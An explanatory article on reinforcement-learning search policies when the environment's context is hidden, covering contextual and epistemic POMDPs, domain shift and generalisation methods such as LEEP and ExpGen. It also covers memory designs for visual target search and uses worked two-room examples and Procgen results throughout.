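# Learned search policies in unseen environments with hidden context: contextual POMDPs and domain shift

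## Searching when the kind of environment is hidden

A search policy is a rule for deciding where to look next. A robot fetching a mug from an unfamiliar kitchen needs one, as does a drone tracing a gas leak to its source. In current work the rule is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts in many practice searches, most of them simulated, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more probable. The trained policy then runs in places that were not part of the practice.

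The places an agent searches differ in ways it isn't told about. Mugs may be kept by the sink or in a cupboard, and the wind may be steady enough to carry a smell in a plume or gusty enough to break the plume up. The context of a search is a feature of this sort that stays fixed for the length of one search (an episode) and affects what the agent observes, how its actions turn out or what earns reward. When the context is hidden, the agent has to find out both where the target is and what sort of place it is searching.

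### One search as a POMDP

Researchers usually model acting on incomplete information as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

Suppose an agent stands in the hall of a building with two rooms, left and right, and one of them holds a target. The state is everything that affects what happens next, here which room holds the target and which rooms the agent has already opened. The agent has two actions, look left and look right. After each action it receives an observation, either the target or an empty room, and a reward of −1. The episode ends when the agent finds the target. The return (the sum of the rewards) is minus the number of looks,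 so the policy with the highest average return needs the fewest looks on average.

A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, μ, γ), where S, A and Ω are the sets of states, actions and observations. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a changes state s to state s′. This probability doesn't depend on anything before s, which is what "Markov" means. The observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward, μ is the distribution of the initial state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, where values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The two-room search is short enough that γ can be 1.

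The agent never sees the state itself. What it has is its history, the list of its actions and observations so far, and a policy in a POMDP maps histories to actions. A more compact summary of the history is the belief b, the probability of each state given everything the agent has done and seen. Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the new state, the factor in front weighs each prediction by how well it accounts for the observation, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the target is on the left with probability 0.7 and the left room looks empty. If looks are reliable, the belief in "left" drops to 0. If the agent overlooks a target in front of it one time in five, the belief drops only to 0.14/0.44, about 0.32, and the left room may deserve another visit. (Looks are reliable in everything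 that follows.)

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the optimal policy, so an agent that keeps it can discard the rest of the history without loss. Computing the belief and the best policy exactly is infeasible for most problems of realistic size, which is one reason to learn a policy instead. A recurrent network carries a vector from each step to the next and can learn to store there whatever part of the belief was useful in training.

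### Adding the context

Now suppose there are two kinds of building. In context A the target is in the left room with probability 0.7, and in context B with probability 0.3. Looking left first takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 looks on average in A and 1.7 in B; looking right first reverses the two figures. An agent that knows the context needs an average of 1.3 looks in either kind of building, while one that doesn't, and meets A and B equally often, needs 1.5 whichever room it tries first. Guessing the context can therefore reduce the average by at most 0.2 looks.

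A contextual POMDP describes such a family of search problems as a single model. *NASimJax* (2026), which presents a simulator for training agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses, gives the general definition, which in the notation above is the tuple (S, A, Ω, C, p(c), T_c, O_c, R_c, μ_c, γ). Here C is the set of contexts and p(c) is the probability of each. One context c is drawn at random at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. The transition function T_c, the observation function O_c, the reward R_c and the initial state distribution μ_c may all depend on c. In the two-room search so far, only μ_c differs between contexts. A slippery floor would change T_c, and a dim camera would change O_c.

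Researchers have studied some of these kinds of variation more than others. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 55 test environments and found that the initial state varied in 42, observations in 29, rewards in 20 and transitions in 19. They attributed the high counts for initial states and observations largely to convenience, since rearranging objects or changing colours in a simulator is easier than building one with adjustable physics.

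An agent can use a hidden context when its observations carry information about it. Suppose the hall has a mat that is green in 90% of A buildings and 10% of B buildings, and grey in the rest. The observation function now also depends on the context. If an agent that started from even odds sees green, it puts probability 0.9 on A and therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the left room, so it looks there first. Its searches average 1.34 looks, so the mat saves 0.16 of the 0.2 looks that full knowledge would save.

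The calculation requires no new theory. Put the context into the state, so that a state is a pair (s, c), and the whole family turns into one large POMDP with initial distribution p(c) μ_c(s). Kirk and colleagues define the model in this way, with the restriction that a transition from (s, c) to (s′, c′) has probability zero whenever c′ differs from c. The belief then covers pairs, and the update is the earlier one with c carried along:

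b′(s′, c) ∝ O_c(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T_c(s′ | s, a) b(s, c)

Adding this up over s′ gives the belief about the context alone:

b′(c) ∝ b(c) · P(o | h, a, c)

Here P(o | h, a, c) is the probability of the latest observation o under context c, given history h and action a. Contexts that made the observation more likely gain probability relative to those that made it less likely. A context that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the agent observes.

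The search itself can provide evidence about the kind of building. In a version of the example without the mat, the agent must find two targets in the same building, one after the other, with the same odds governing each. If the first is on the left, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the probability that the second is also on the left becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The second search then takes 1.42 looks on average instead of 1.5. With only one target and no mat, the hidden context doesn't affect what the agent should do, and the problem is fully described by an ordinary POMDP in which the target is equally likely to be on either side.

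### Where the model comes from, and what counts as context

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the contextual model. Its main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender, location or device. The site has none of this information about a new visitor, so it has to infer it from the pages the visitor opens while choosing which content and advertisements to show. In this version of the model, the state is visible and only the context is hidden.

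Hallak and colleagues knew that a POMDP could include the context in its state, but they argued against it. States from different contexts form separate chains with no transitions between them, so one transition table per context is more compact than a single large table, and a general POMDP is more complicated than the problem requires. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2026), in *C-IDS*, raise a similar objection for planning with a list of known contexts. These objections are about computation, since the large POMDP is mathematically equivalent but a given solver may be unable to solve it. Hallak and colleagues also did not assume a distribution p(c), and let the environment choose the context in any way, even adversarially.

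Their own procedure sorts past episodes into clusters, one for each context. In a new episode, it explores for a while, assigns the episode to a cluster, and then acts on that cluster's model. In a test of the sorting step with five contexts and 100 states, sorting failed when episodes were shorter than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000. Having more short episodes did not make up for their being too short. The agent in that test moved at random and began with no model of any context, so its task was much harder than that of an agent that already knows what a green mat means. Still, the result shows that identifying a context can depend on how much information a single episode contains, however many episodes there are.

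The work above treats context as something the environment imposes. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) proposes dividing contexts into environment-imposed ones ("allogenic"), such as gravity, payload weight or a building's layout, and agent-driven ones ("autogenic"), such as battery level, motor wear or a goal the agent has set for itself. An agent can only adapt to gravity, but it can choose actions that use less of its battery. Environment-imposed contexts mostly stay fixed and occasionally jump, while agent-driven ones drift during an episode.

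Under the definition of Hallak and colleagues, a battery that runs down belongs to the state, because context cannot change during an episode. One may therefore read the proposal as a request to model some parts of the state separately, though it includes no experiments to show the benefit. The distinction between environment-imposed and agent-driven context also depends on the point of view, as Biedenkapp concedes. Another robot in the building is environment-imposed context if it follows a set plan, but agent-driven context if it reacts to the searcher. Environment-imposed context is the main concern for a policy that moves to a new building.

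### Training in some contexts, testing in others

Training usually aims at the highest mean return over the training contexts:

J_train(π) = average, over c drawn from p_train, of the expected return of policy π in context c

J_test(π) is the same average over the test contexts, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

A test is zero-shot when the policy gets no further training in the new contexts. Kirk and colleagues allow a zero-shot policy to have memory, so its behaviour may change within an episode as the history grows.

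A policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. An agent that tosses a coin to choose the first room needs 1.5 looks on average in every two-room building, including A and B, so its gap is always zero. But the agent that reads the mat does better wherever the mat keeps its meaning. Kirk and colleagues give the same warning about random policies, and recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

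Training for the best average result can produce a policy that does poorly in a rare context. Suppose 95% of the training buildings are of kind A. Always looking left then takes 0.95 × 1.3 + 0.05 × 1.7 = 1.32 looks on average, slightly fewer than the 1.34 needed when following the mat, so the trained policy ignores the mat. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) instead optimizes the return in the worst context, for cases such as a conservation plan on which experts disagree and nobody can say how probable each expert's model is. Under this objective the agent should follow the mat, which takes 1.34 looks in either kind of building. Always looking left saves 0.02 looks on average but takes 1.7 looks in B buildings, 0.36 more than following the mat. Optimizing for the worst context need not make planning harder in principle. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon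 Objectives* (2026) shows that, with a finite number of steps and a finite set of candidate models, the problem stays in the same complexity class as ordinary POMDPs, PSPACE (problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps not in a moderate time).

### Three ways for a trained policy to fail

Domain shift is any difference between training conditions and the conditions of use. The two-room search separates three forms of it. In the table, context C is a third kind of building, where the target is on the left one time in ten and the mat is always green.

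| Failure | Training buildings | Buildings in use | What the trained policy does | Looks in training | Looks in use | Fewest possible in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context absent from training | A and B equally often | C only | follows the mat | 1.34 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Prior shift | 95% A, 5% B | 5% A, 95% B | always looks left first | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| Observation shift | A and B equally often | A and B equally often, colours of the mat reversed | follows the mat | 1.34 | 1.66 | 1.34 |

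In C the policy goes left because green meant A in training. An agent that computed its belief exactly would make the same mistake, because its prior gave C probability zero, and no observation can raise a probability of zero.

How difficult an unseen context is depends on where it lies relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 falls within the training range. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combines two values that appeared in training but never together, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside the training range. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to produce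 the right behaviour under extrapolation, and think it will require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how contexts vary, or adaptation during use. Similarly, a building with the target on the left half the time would lie between A and B, while C lies outside them.

Prior shift changes how often each context occurs but not the contexts themselves. What the agent learned about A and B remains true, so an agent that keeps a belief about its context can use evidence to correct the wrong starting odds. If it begins at 19 to 1 in favour of A, it still favours A at about 2 to 1 after one grey mat, but a second independent clue of the same strength brings the odds to more than 4 to 1 in favour of B. A network that learned to look left regardless of the mat cannot make this correction, because nothing in its training rewarded attention to the mat.

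Under observation shift, the same situation produces different observations. The buildings and their proportions are unchanged, but the mats are now mostly grey in A and mostly green in B, so the policy picks the worse room first in nine buildings out of ten. More evidence makes this worse. With three independent clues and a majority vote, the agent would need 1.31 looks on average if the clues kept their meaning and 1.69 if all of them reversed it. The agent also becomes more confident as its choices get worse, so its confidence can't be used to detect the problem.

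### Inference, randomisation and adaptation

Context inference means estimating the hidden context from the history and acting on the estimate, as the agent does when it reads the mat. The estimate need not be an explicit probability. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that turns the last few observations and actions into a short vector, and they judge the vector by how well it helps predict the next observation. Stronger gravity changes how an object falls, so the vector has to reflect gravity for the prediction to succeed. On simulated control tasks with contexts outside the training distribution, their agent scored up to 96.4% higher than agents that did not account for context.

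Such a comparison is informative only if the context matters and the current state does not already reveal it. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) had an agent move randomly on a small walled grid while a hidden wind, different in each episode, pushed it. They measured how much knowing the wind improves a prediction of the agent's next position from its current position and action. The improvement was 0.871 nats (a unit of information) when averaged evenly over all positions and winds, but only 0.077 when positions were weighted by how much time the agent spent there under each wind. The wind had pushed the agent towards the downwind walls, where its position already gave evidence of the wind's direction and the wall blocked further drift. When they moved the agent to a random cell every two steps, the improvement rose to 0.723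 nats. A benchmark can therefore vary the context widely and still leave an inference method little room to improve predictions. They trained no policies, so these figures describe prediction under random movement and would change for an agent pursuing a goal.

Domain randomisation means training across many deliberately varied contexts, in the hope that their range will include the one where the policy is used. But Biedenkapp points out that a policy with no access to the context can only learn what works on average. In the paper's extreme case, actions and contexts can each be 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward only when the two differ, so an agent that can't see the context can't tell which action is right. The same problem arises in a milder form with the mat. If the trainers reverse its colours in half of the practice buildings, the mat no longer carries any information and the policy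 learns to ignore it. Searches then average 1.5 looks everywhere, which is 0.16 fewer than before in a reversed building and 0.16 more in an ordinary one. This randomisation therefore shortens searches overall if reversed buildings turn out to be common, and lengthens them if they are rare.

Domain adaptation means changing a model's inputs, features or weights so that it works in a new domain. For the reversed mats, swapping the two colours before they reach the policy is enough to bring the average number of looks back down from 1.66 to 1.34. Kirk and colleagues exclude such methods from zero-shot generalisation because they use data from the test contexts, which the agent has to collect by searching. A first look succeeds in 66% of searches when the mat has its old meaning and in 34% when the meaning is reversed, so each failed first look is weak evidence of a reversal. An agent that starts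 with even odds on a reversal would need five more failed first looks than successful ones to reach odds of about 28 to 1. In reversed buildings, this takes about 16 searches on average, with an expected 1.66 looks per search rather than 1.34.

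## Guessing the label of a new image: how limited training hides the context

The agent in the two-room search did not know which kind of building it was in because nothing it could see indicated this. An agent that can see everything may be similarly uncertain about its context. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed that a fully observable problem becomes partially observable for an agent that has trained on too few contexts. In their first example, the agent looks at a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right.

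### One image, up to twenty guesses

The images come from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories. The agent sees a single image throughout each episode. Each wrong guess earns −1 and a correct guess earns 0. The episode ends after a correct guess or 20 steps. The agent trained on 10,000 images and was then tested on images it had not seen.

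Since the image determines the label, the agent sees the whole state, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the special case of a POMDP in which nothing is hidden. Every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that uses no memory or randomness, so it always takes the same action in the same state. A wrong guess doesn't change the state, so such a policy repeats the guess. This does no harm on the training images, because the policy has learned their labels and never needs a second guess. On a new image that it misclassifies, it gives the same wrong answer 20 times.

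Ghosh and colleagues observed this with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state and picks the action with the highest estimate. They gave it the outcome of every label for every training image, so a lack of exploration in training can't explain the failure. They compared it with two variants. One followed DQN for the first guess and then guessed uniformly at random. The other always guessed the label that a classifier ranked highest among those that hadn't already failed. All three did equally well on the training images, but DQN did worst on the new ones.

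Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new images. The repeating policy then averages 0.1 × (−20) = −2. Elimination makes at most nine wrong guesses, so its average is no worse than 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9. It is −0.5 if the nine remaining labels come in random order, and −0.1 if the second guess is always right. Random guessing after the first failure averages about −0.88, because it can repeat labels that have already failed. A test that allowed one guess per image would give all these policies the same score.

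Elimination requires the agent to remember its guesses. Without memory, the best it can do is guess at random with suitable probabilities. If it picks label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct, so with no step limit the expected number of wrong guesses is

Σ_y p(y)/π(y) − 1

where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). With 0.9 on the favourite label and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the agent should pick the favourite half the time, and it makes 2.6 wrong guesses on average. That is far better than repeating one answer forever, but elimination needs only 0.5.

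Adding memory to the network doesn't guarantee that it will learn elimination, since a policy that is always right in training has no failed guesses to learn from. The network may even use its memory to recognise the training contexts. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues trained a network with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as random movement in new ones. Their explanation is that an agent can work out from its collisions which training maze it is in, then follow the route it learned for that maze.

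### The epistemic POMDP

Many labelling rules agree on all 10,000 training images but disagree about a new one. Ghosh and colleagues stress that the agent can see the new image and is uncertain only about how the environment will respond to each guess. The correct rule works like a hidden context for the agent because it stays fixed during the episode and determines which guess ends it.

Let M be one possible environment, here a complete labelling rule, and let D be everything the training contexts revealed. A prior P(M) gives the probability of each environment before training, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in one environment M, drawn from P(M | D), and the agent isn't told which one. The state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. This is the contextual model with M as the context and the posterior as its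 distribution. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance in the environment.

Proposition 5.1 connects this imaginary problem to the real test. Write J_M(π) for the expected return of policy π in environment M. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws M from the posterior, so the expected return there is

J_po(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

The real test takes place in one true environment. Assume that this environment is itself a draw from P(M), and that D came from it. Bayes' rule then makes P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment given the training data, and the expected test return is the same sum:

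E[J_M(π) | D] = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π) = J_po(π)

The equality holds for every policy, so the policy that is best in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected return at test time.

The proof depends on the prior being correct. Suppose the agent's posterior for a blurry image is 0.6 for "shirt" and 0.4 for "coat". Trying "shirt" first should then lead to 0.4 wrong guesses on average. If 60% of such images are actually coats, the average is 0.6, and trying "coat" first would be better. Nobody can write down the correct prior over the layouts of real houses, so the proposition gives the right objective but no way to compute it. The objective is also an average over the environments that fit the data, so the optimal policy may do badly in the true environment.

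### When the best policy looks wrong in training

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure if the robot can read it, or look through the windows of the habitats, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo. After enough practice, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better choice in each of them. But if it can read only 80% of new maps, it should use the windows in a new zoo, even though this is suboptimal in every zoo where it trained. More practice in those same zoos would only strengthen its preference for the map.

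Using the windows isn't the best choice in any environment the robot considers possible, either. In each of them, the new map has a definite meaning, and going straight to the enclosure it indicates would always succeed. The windows are worth using only because the robot doesn't know which meaning is right.

The same thing happens in a smaller example with two equally likely environments, A and B. Staying put earns 0 in both. One kind of switch earns 1 in A and −2 in B, and the other earns −2 in A and 1 in B. Either switch averages −0.5, so a memoryless agent should stay put, even though that is optimal in neither environment. If the episode is long enough, an agent that can see and remember its rewards can do better by trying one switch, learning from the reward which environment it is in, and earning 1 on every later step.

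Random behaviour helped in the guessing game, and many reinforcement learning algorithms already give the policy a small bonus for acting randomly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a bonus can fail badly if it ignores what the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent might have to make ten left-or-right choices in a row. The goal is at the end of either ten lefts or ten rights, and the agent returns to the start after each failure. The best memoryless policy makes the first choice at random and then keeps going the same way, so half its attempts succeed. With a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later choice, the success rate falls to about 19%. If every choice is random, it is 1 in 1,024. The agent should therefore act randomly only at the first choice, where it doesn't know which direction is correct.

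### LEEP: randomness where policies disagree

Ghosh and colleagues derived the algorithm LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) from this analysis. It trains several policies on different selections of the training contexts and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

1. For each of four policies, draw a set of contexts at random, with replacement, from the training contexts. The sets overlap, and each stands in for one sample from the posterior.
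2. Let each policy practise in its own set and update it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Form a combined policy. In each state, give every action the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. During the updates, subtract a penalty from each policy's objective that grows with its distance from the combined policy.
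5. After training, use only the combined policy.

Suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging them would give left a probability of 0.7. The LEEP rule gives each direction 0.5, so the action that only one policy favours keeps a substantial probability. The penalty discourages memorisation by pushing a policy that has learned the route through one maze towards behaviour it shares with policies that never practised there. However, LEEP's policies have no memory, so they can randomise usefully but cannot rule out actions that have already failed.

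Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays new ones. They chose four games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO alone in Maze, Heist (a maze with keys and locks) and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO less than LEEP did, and averaging the policies gave a lower score than taking the maximum.

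They published these results as curves. Zisselman and colleagues later reported scores for all 16 games, with half as many training steps. The table shows eight of the games and includes IDAAC, which trains a network to ignore irrelevant features of the image, and the PPO-based version of their own method, ExpGen.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, training levels | LEEP, new levels | IDAAC, new levels | ExpGen, new levels |
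|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

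LEEP beat PPO on new levels in only three of the 16 games: Maze, Heist and BigFish. Its earlier advantage in Dodgeball did not reappear. In StarPilot, BossFight and Miner it did badly even on the training levels, so it had trouble learning those games at all. One likely cause is that LEEP splits the practice PPO gives one policy among four. StarPilot again shows why the gap is a poor measure by itself, because LEEP's gap there is half of PPO's but its score on new levels is about an eighth of PPO's.

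### Better ways to explore

Moving at random explores a maze slowly, so ExpGen trains a separate exploration policy, with memory, and rewards it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the episode. It also trains ten ordinary policies to maximise reward. On a new level, the agent follows the ordinary policies when enough of them agree on an action, and otherwise explores for a random number of steps. Exploration carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking. With 200 training mazes, the generalisation gap was 1.7% for the exploration policy and 38.8% for an ordinary one. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, against 66% for LEEP, and beat LEEP in 15 of the 16 games. But IDAAC scored three times as high as ExpGen in BigFish, where the levels vary in visual details that a policy can learn to ignore. Building ExpGen on IDAAC instead of PPO kept that score and most of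 the gain in Maze and Heist.

The idea also works when an agent learns by copying people. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded people playing Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level and others saw only their immediate surroundings, but the networks trained on the recordings always received a view of the whole level. Both kinds of network came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the networks that copied the restricted players kept improving as training went on, while the others got slightly worse. The restricted players took longer routes (52 steps on average in Maze, compared with 29), so their recordings contained more data. When the researchers added recordings of fully informed players to match the total number of steps, the network that copied those players still overfitted.

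A restricted player, like the zookeeper looking through the windows, uses a method that doesn't depend on recognising the place. The theory in the same work gives an upper bound on the loss in new tasks. The bound includes a term proportional to √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving this term takes either four times as many tasks or a quarter of the information. In a test with a real robot that had practised inserting pegs of two shapes, using a mask to hide the hole from the demonstrator raised the robot's success on two new shapes from 20% and 17% to 100% and 96%. But the demonstrator still needs enough information to do the task. When heavy visual noise replaced the mask, the demonstrators' own success rate fell to 58%, and the robot did worse even on the shapes it had practised.

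Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later applied the argument to language models in *Beyond Markovian*. They point out that a model can maximise its training reward by memorising the answers to its training problems, without learning how to recover from a mistake. In a small demonstration, they trained networks to produce the same symbol three times in a row. The rewarded symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. A network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training answers and failed the test, while a network rewarded for moving on from sequences that had already failed found the new answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, the full method raised average accuracy over a standard algorithm by between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The smaller effect is plausible because a model working on a mathematics problem gets no signal that an attempt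 was wrong and has to assess this itself. *Learning to Explore* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained to explore during use also did better on unfamiliar tasks and applications, but took longer to run.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how a player choosing actions uniformly at random scores on the same levels as trained policies. In Heist, the random player averaged 3.15 on new levels, and PPO's 2.88 was statistically indistinguishable from that. Comparison with the scores in the table is rough because different papers use different levels, but it suggests that PPO's 2.4 in Heist was no better than chance and that LEEP's 4.5 was a modest real gain. In Miner, LEEP's 1.1 was also about chance level, as the random player scored 1.17.

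Keshari also tested each trained PPO policy both by sampling actions from its probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. In Miner, sampling scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, which is worse than random play. The agent seems to have been stuck in a failing routine that a random move would break, like the repeated wrong guess in the image task, although Keshari did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.8 against 22.9 for sampling. These mixed results fit the theory that randomness helps only in some situations.

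### Whether more training contexts solve the problem

In principle, a developer who can generate levels automatically could solve this problem by generating more of them. As the training data grow, fewer environments remain plausible, and once a single policy is optimal in all of them, the agent no longer needs to know which is the true one. Ghosh and colleagues accept that a zookeeper with enough training zoos could learn to rely on the map.

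The data must come from new contexts, however. When Keshari trained longer on the same 200 Heist levels, the score on those levels rose to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but the score on new levels did not improve. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that about 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, whose grid worlds are simpler and less varied. Rimon and Tamar (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, give a theoretical reason for such differences. In their analysis, the number of training tasks that guarantees near-optimal behaviour depends on how many dimensions the tasks vary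 in. The number of training scenes also matters in visual search, as the next section describes.

Even then, the problem shrinks only in proportion to the errors. If more images raise first-guess accuracy from 90% to 99%, the repeating policy improves from −2 to −0.2, and the worst case for elimination improves from −0.9 to −0.09. Repetition still loses more than twice as much, though the difference may by then be too small to matter. More contexts of the same kind also don't help when the test contexts come from elsewhere, as with the symbol 2 that never earned a reward in training, or when the observations don't reveal the context at all, as in the hall of a two-room building without a mat.

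## Finding targets in unseen landscapes: memory and the number of training scenes

The agent in the image task could see everything at once, but in visual search most of the scene is out of view, so the agent also has to remember what it has already looked at. In the master's thesis *Learning to Search for Targets* (Linköping University and the Swedish Defence Research Agency), Lundin used reinforcement learning to train an agent for this task, with applications such as search and rescue in mind.

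### A small window on a large scene

The agent sees a scene through a window that shows only a small part of it. At each step a neural network receives the image in the window and the window's position. One output signals whether a target is visible, and another controls where the agent looks next. The network learns both outputs from sample searches, so it has to learn what a target looks like and where targets tend to be. It can fail by looking in the wrong places or by overlooking a target in the window.

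Each generated scene is a context. The agent has observed only the parts that have passed through its window, and the rest of the layout, including any targets there, is hidden. It can learn in advance only the patterns that the scenes share.

Suppose a scene has 100 window positions and one target. A sweep that visits every position once in a fixed order takes 50.5 looks on average. Now suppose 20 of the positions lie along the edge of a forest, and the target is at one of these in 80% of scenes. An agent with a map of the forest would search the edge first and need 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 60.5 = 20.5 looks on average. The searching agent has no map and must find the edge, then infer from what it has seen where the edge continues, so even a good policy needs more than 20.5 looks.

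Lundin tested the agent in three simulated environments (Gaussian, Terrain and Camera) against baselines that, like the sweep, ignore the scene's appearance. With the better of two memories, the agent searched more efficiently than these baselines, which suggests that it had learned to use appearance. It also performed about as well as a human searcher. This comparison is useful, but a person's search may be far from optimal in an artificial scene with unfamiliar patterns.

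### A vector or a map

The first of the two memories was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network that stores the past in a single vector. In simplified form, each step changes the vector m as follows:

m′ = f ⊙ m + w

Here ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, f sets how much of each stored number to keep, and w is the new information. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which presents a spatial memory for legged robots exploring mazes, points out that memories of this type keep no explicit link between information and the place where the agent acquired it. An LSTM can still store that there was a forest edge in the north-west, but it has to learn its own code for "north-west" and how to use that code when choosing where to look next.

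The second memory was spatial, a grid laid out like the scene, and the network stored what it saw at each place in the cell for that place. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Neural Map*, had already built a two-dimensional memory of this kind for agents in mazes. It outperformed earlier memory designs and also worked in environments unseen in training. In Lundin's comparison, the spatial memory searched better than the LSTM, coped with larger search areas, and generalised better from a limited number of training scenes.

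The map has an advantage in larger areas because its memory grows with the grid. Recording which positions the agent has already searched takes 100 yes-or-no values on a 10 × 10 grid and 400 on a 20 × 20 grid. The map has one cell for each position, while the LSTM has to fit the extra values into a vector of the same length.

A policy with a map could also need fewer training scenes, because its network can apply one rule everywhere on the map. Suppose the target is always one step east of a landmark. On a 10 × 10 grid, the landmark can be in 90 positions. A network that reads the map with the same small filter at every cell (a convolution) can learn the rule from one position and apply it in all 90. At the other extreme, a network that had to learn the rule separately for each position could handle only the positions in its training scenes. With one randomly placed landmark per scene, 50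 scenes cover 43% of the positions on average, and 200 scenes cover 89%. On a 20 × 20 grid, the landmark can be in 380 positions, and 200 scenes cover only 41% of them. An LSTM should fall between these extremes, because it receives the position as an input and can learn to treat nearby positions alike.

Training on fewer scenes may weaken target recognition as well as memory, because the network gets fewer examples of targets and backgrounds. Some searches in new scenes may therefore fail because the network doesn't recognise the target.

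The map also depends on knowing where the agent is. Lundin's agent receives its exact position, but a robot whose position estimate drifts would store what it sees in the wrong cells. Nor does a grid guarantee that the network stores anything useful in it. *Remember Where You Walk* therefore adds a second training task, in which the network has to reconstruct the layout of the maze from its memory. (Transformers, which can look back over a stored sequence of past observations, are another option, and one that researchers have used for object search in houses.)

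### New scenes from the same generator

*Learning to Search for Targets* points out that environments may differ greatly, and that a learned searcher can suit any environment that supplies enough training samples. The thesis tests whether the agent can handle new scenes from the same generator that produced its training scenes. Their layouts are new, but any rule the generator uses to place targets still holds.

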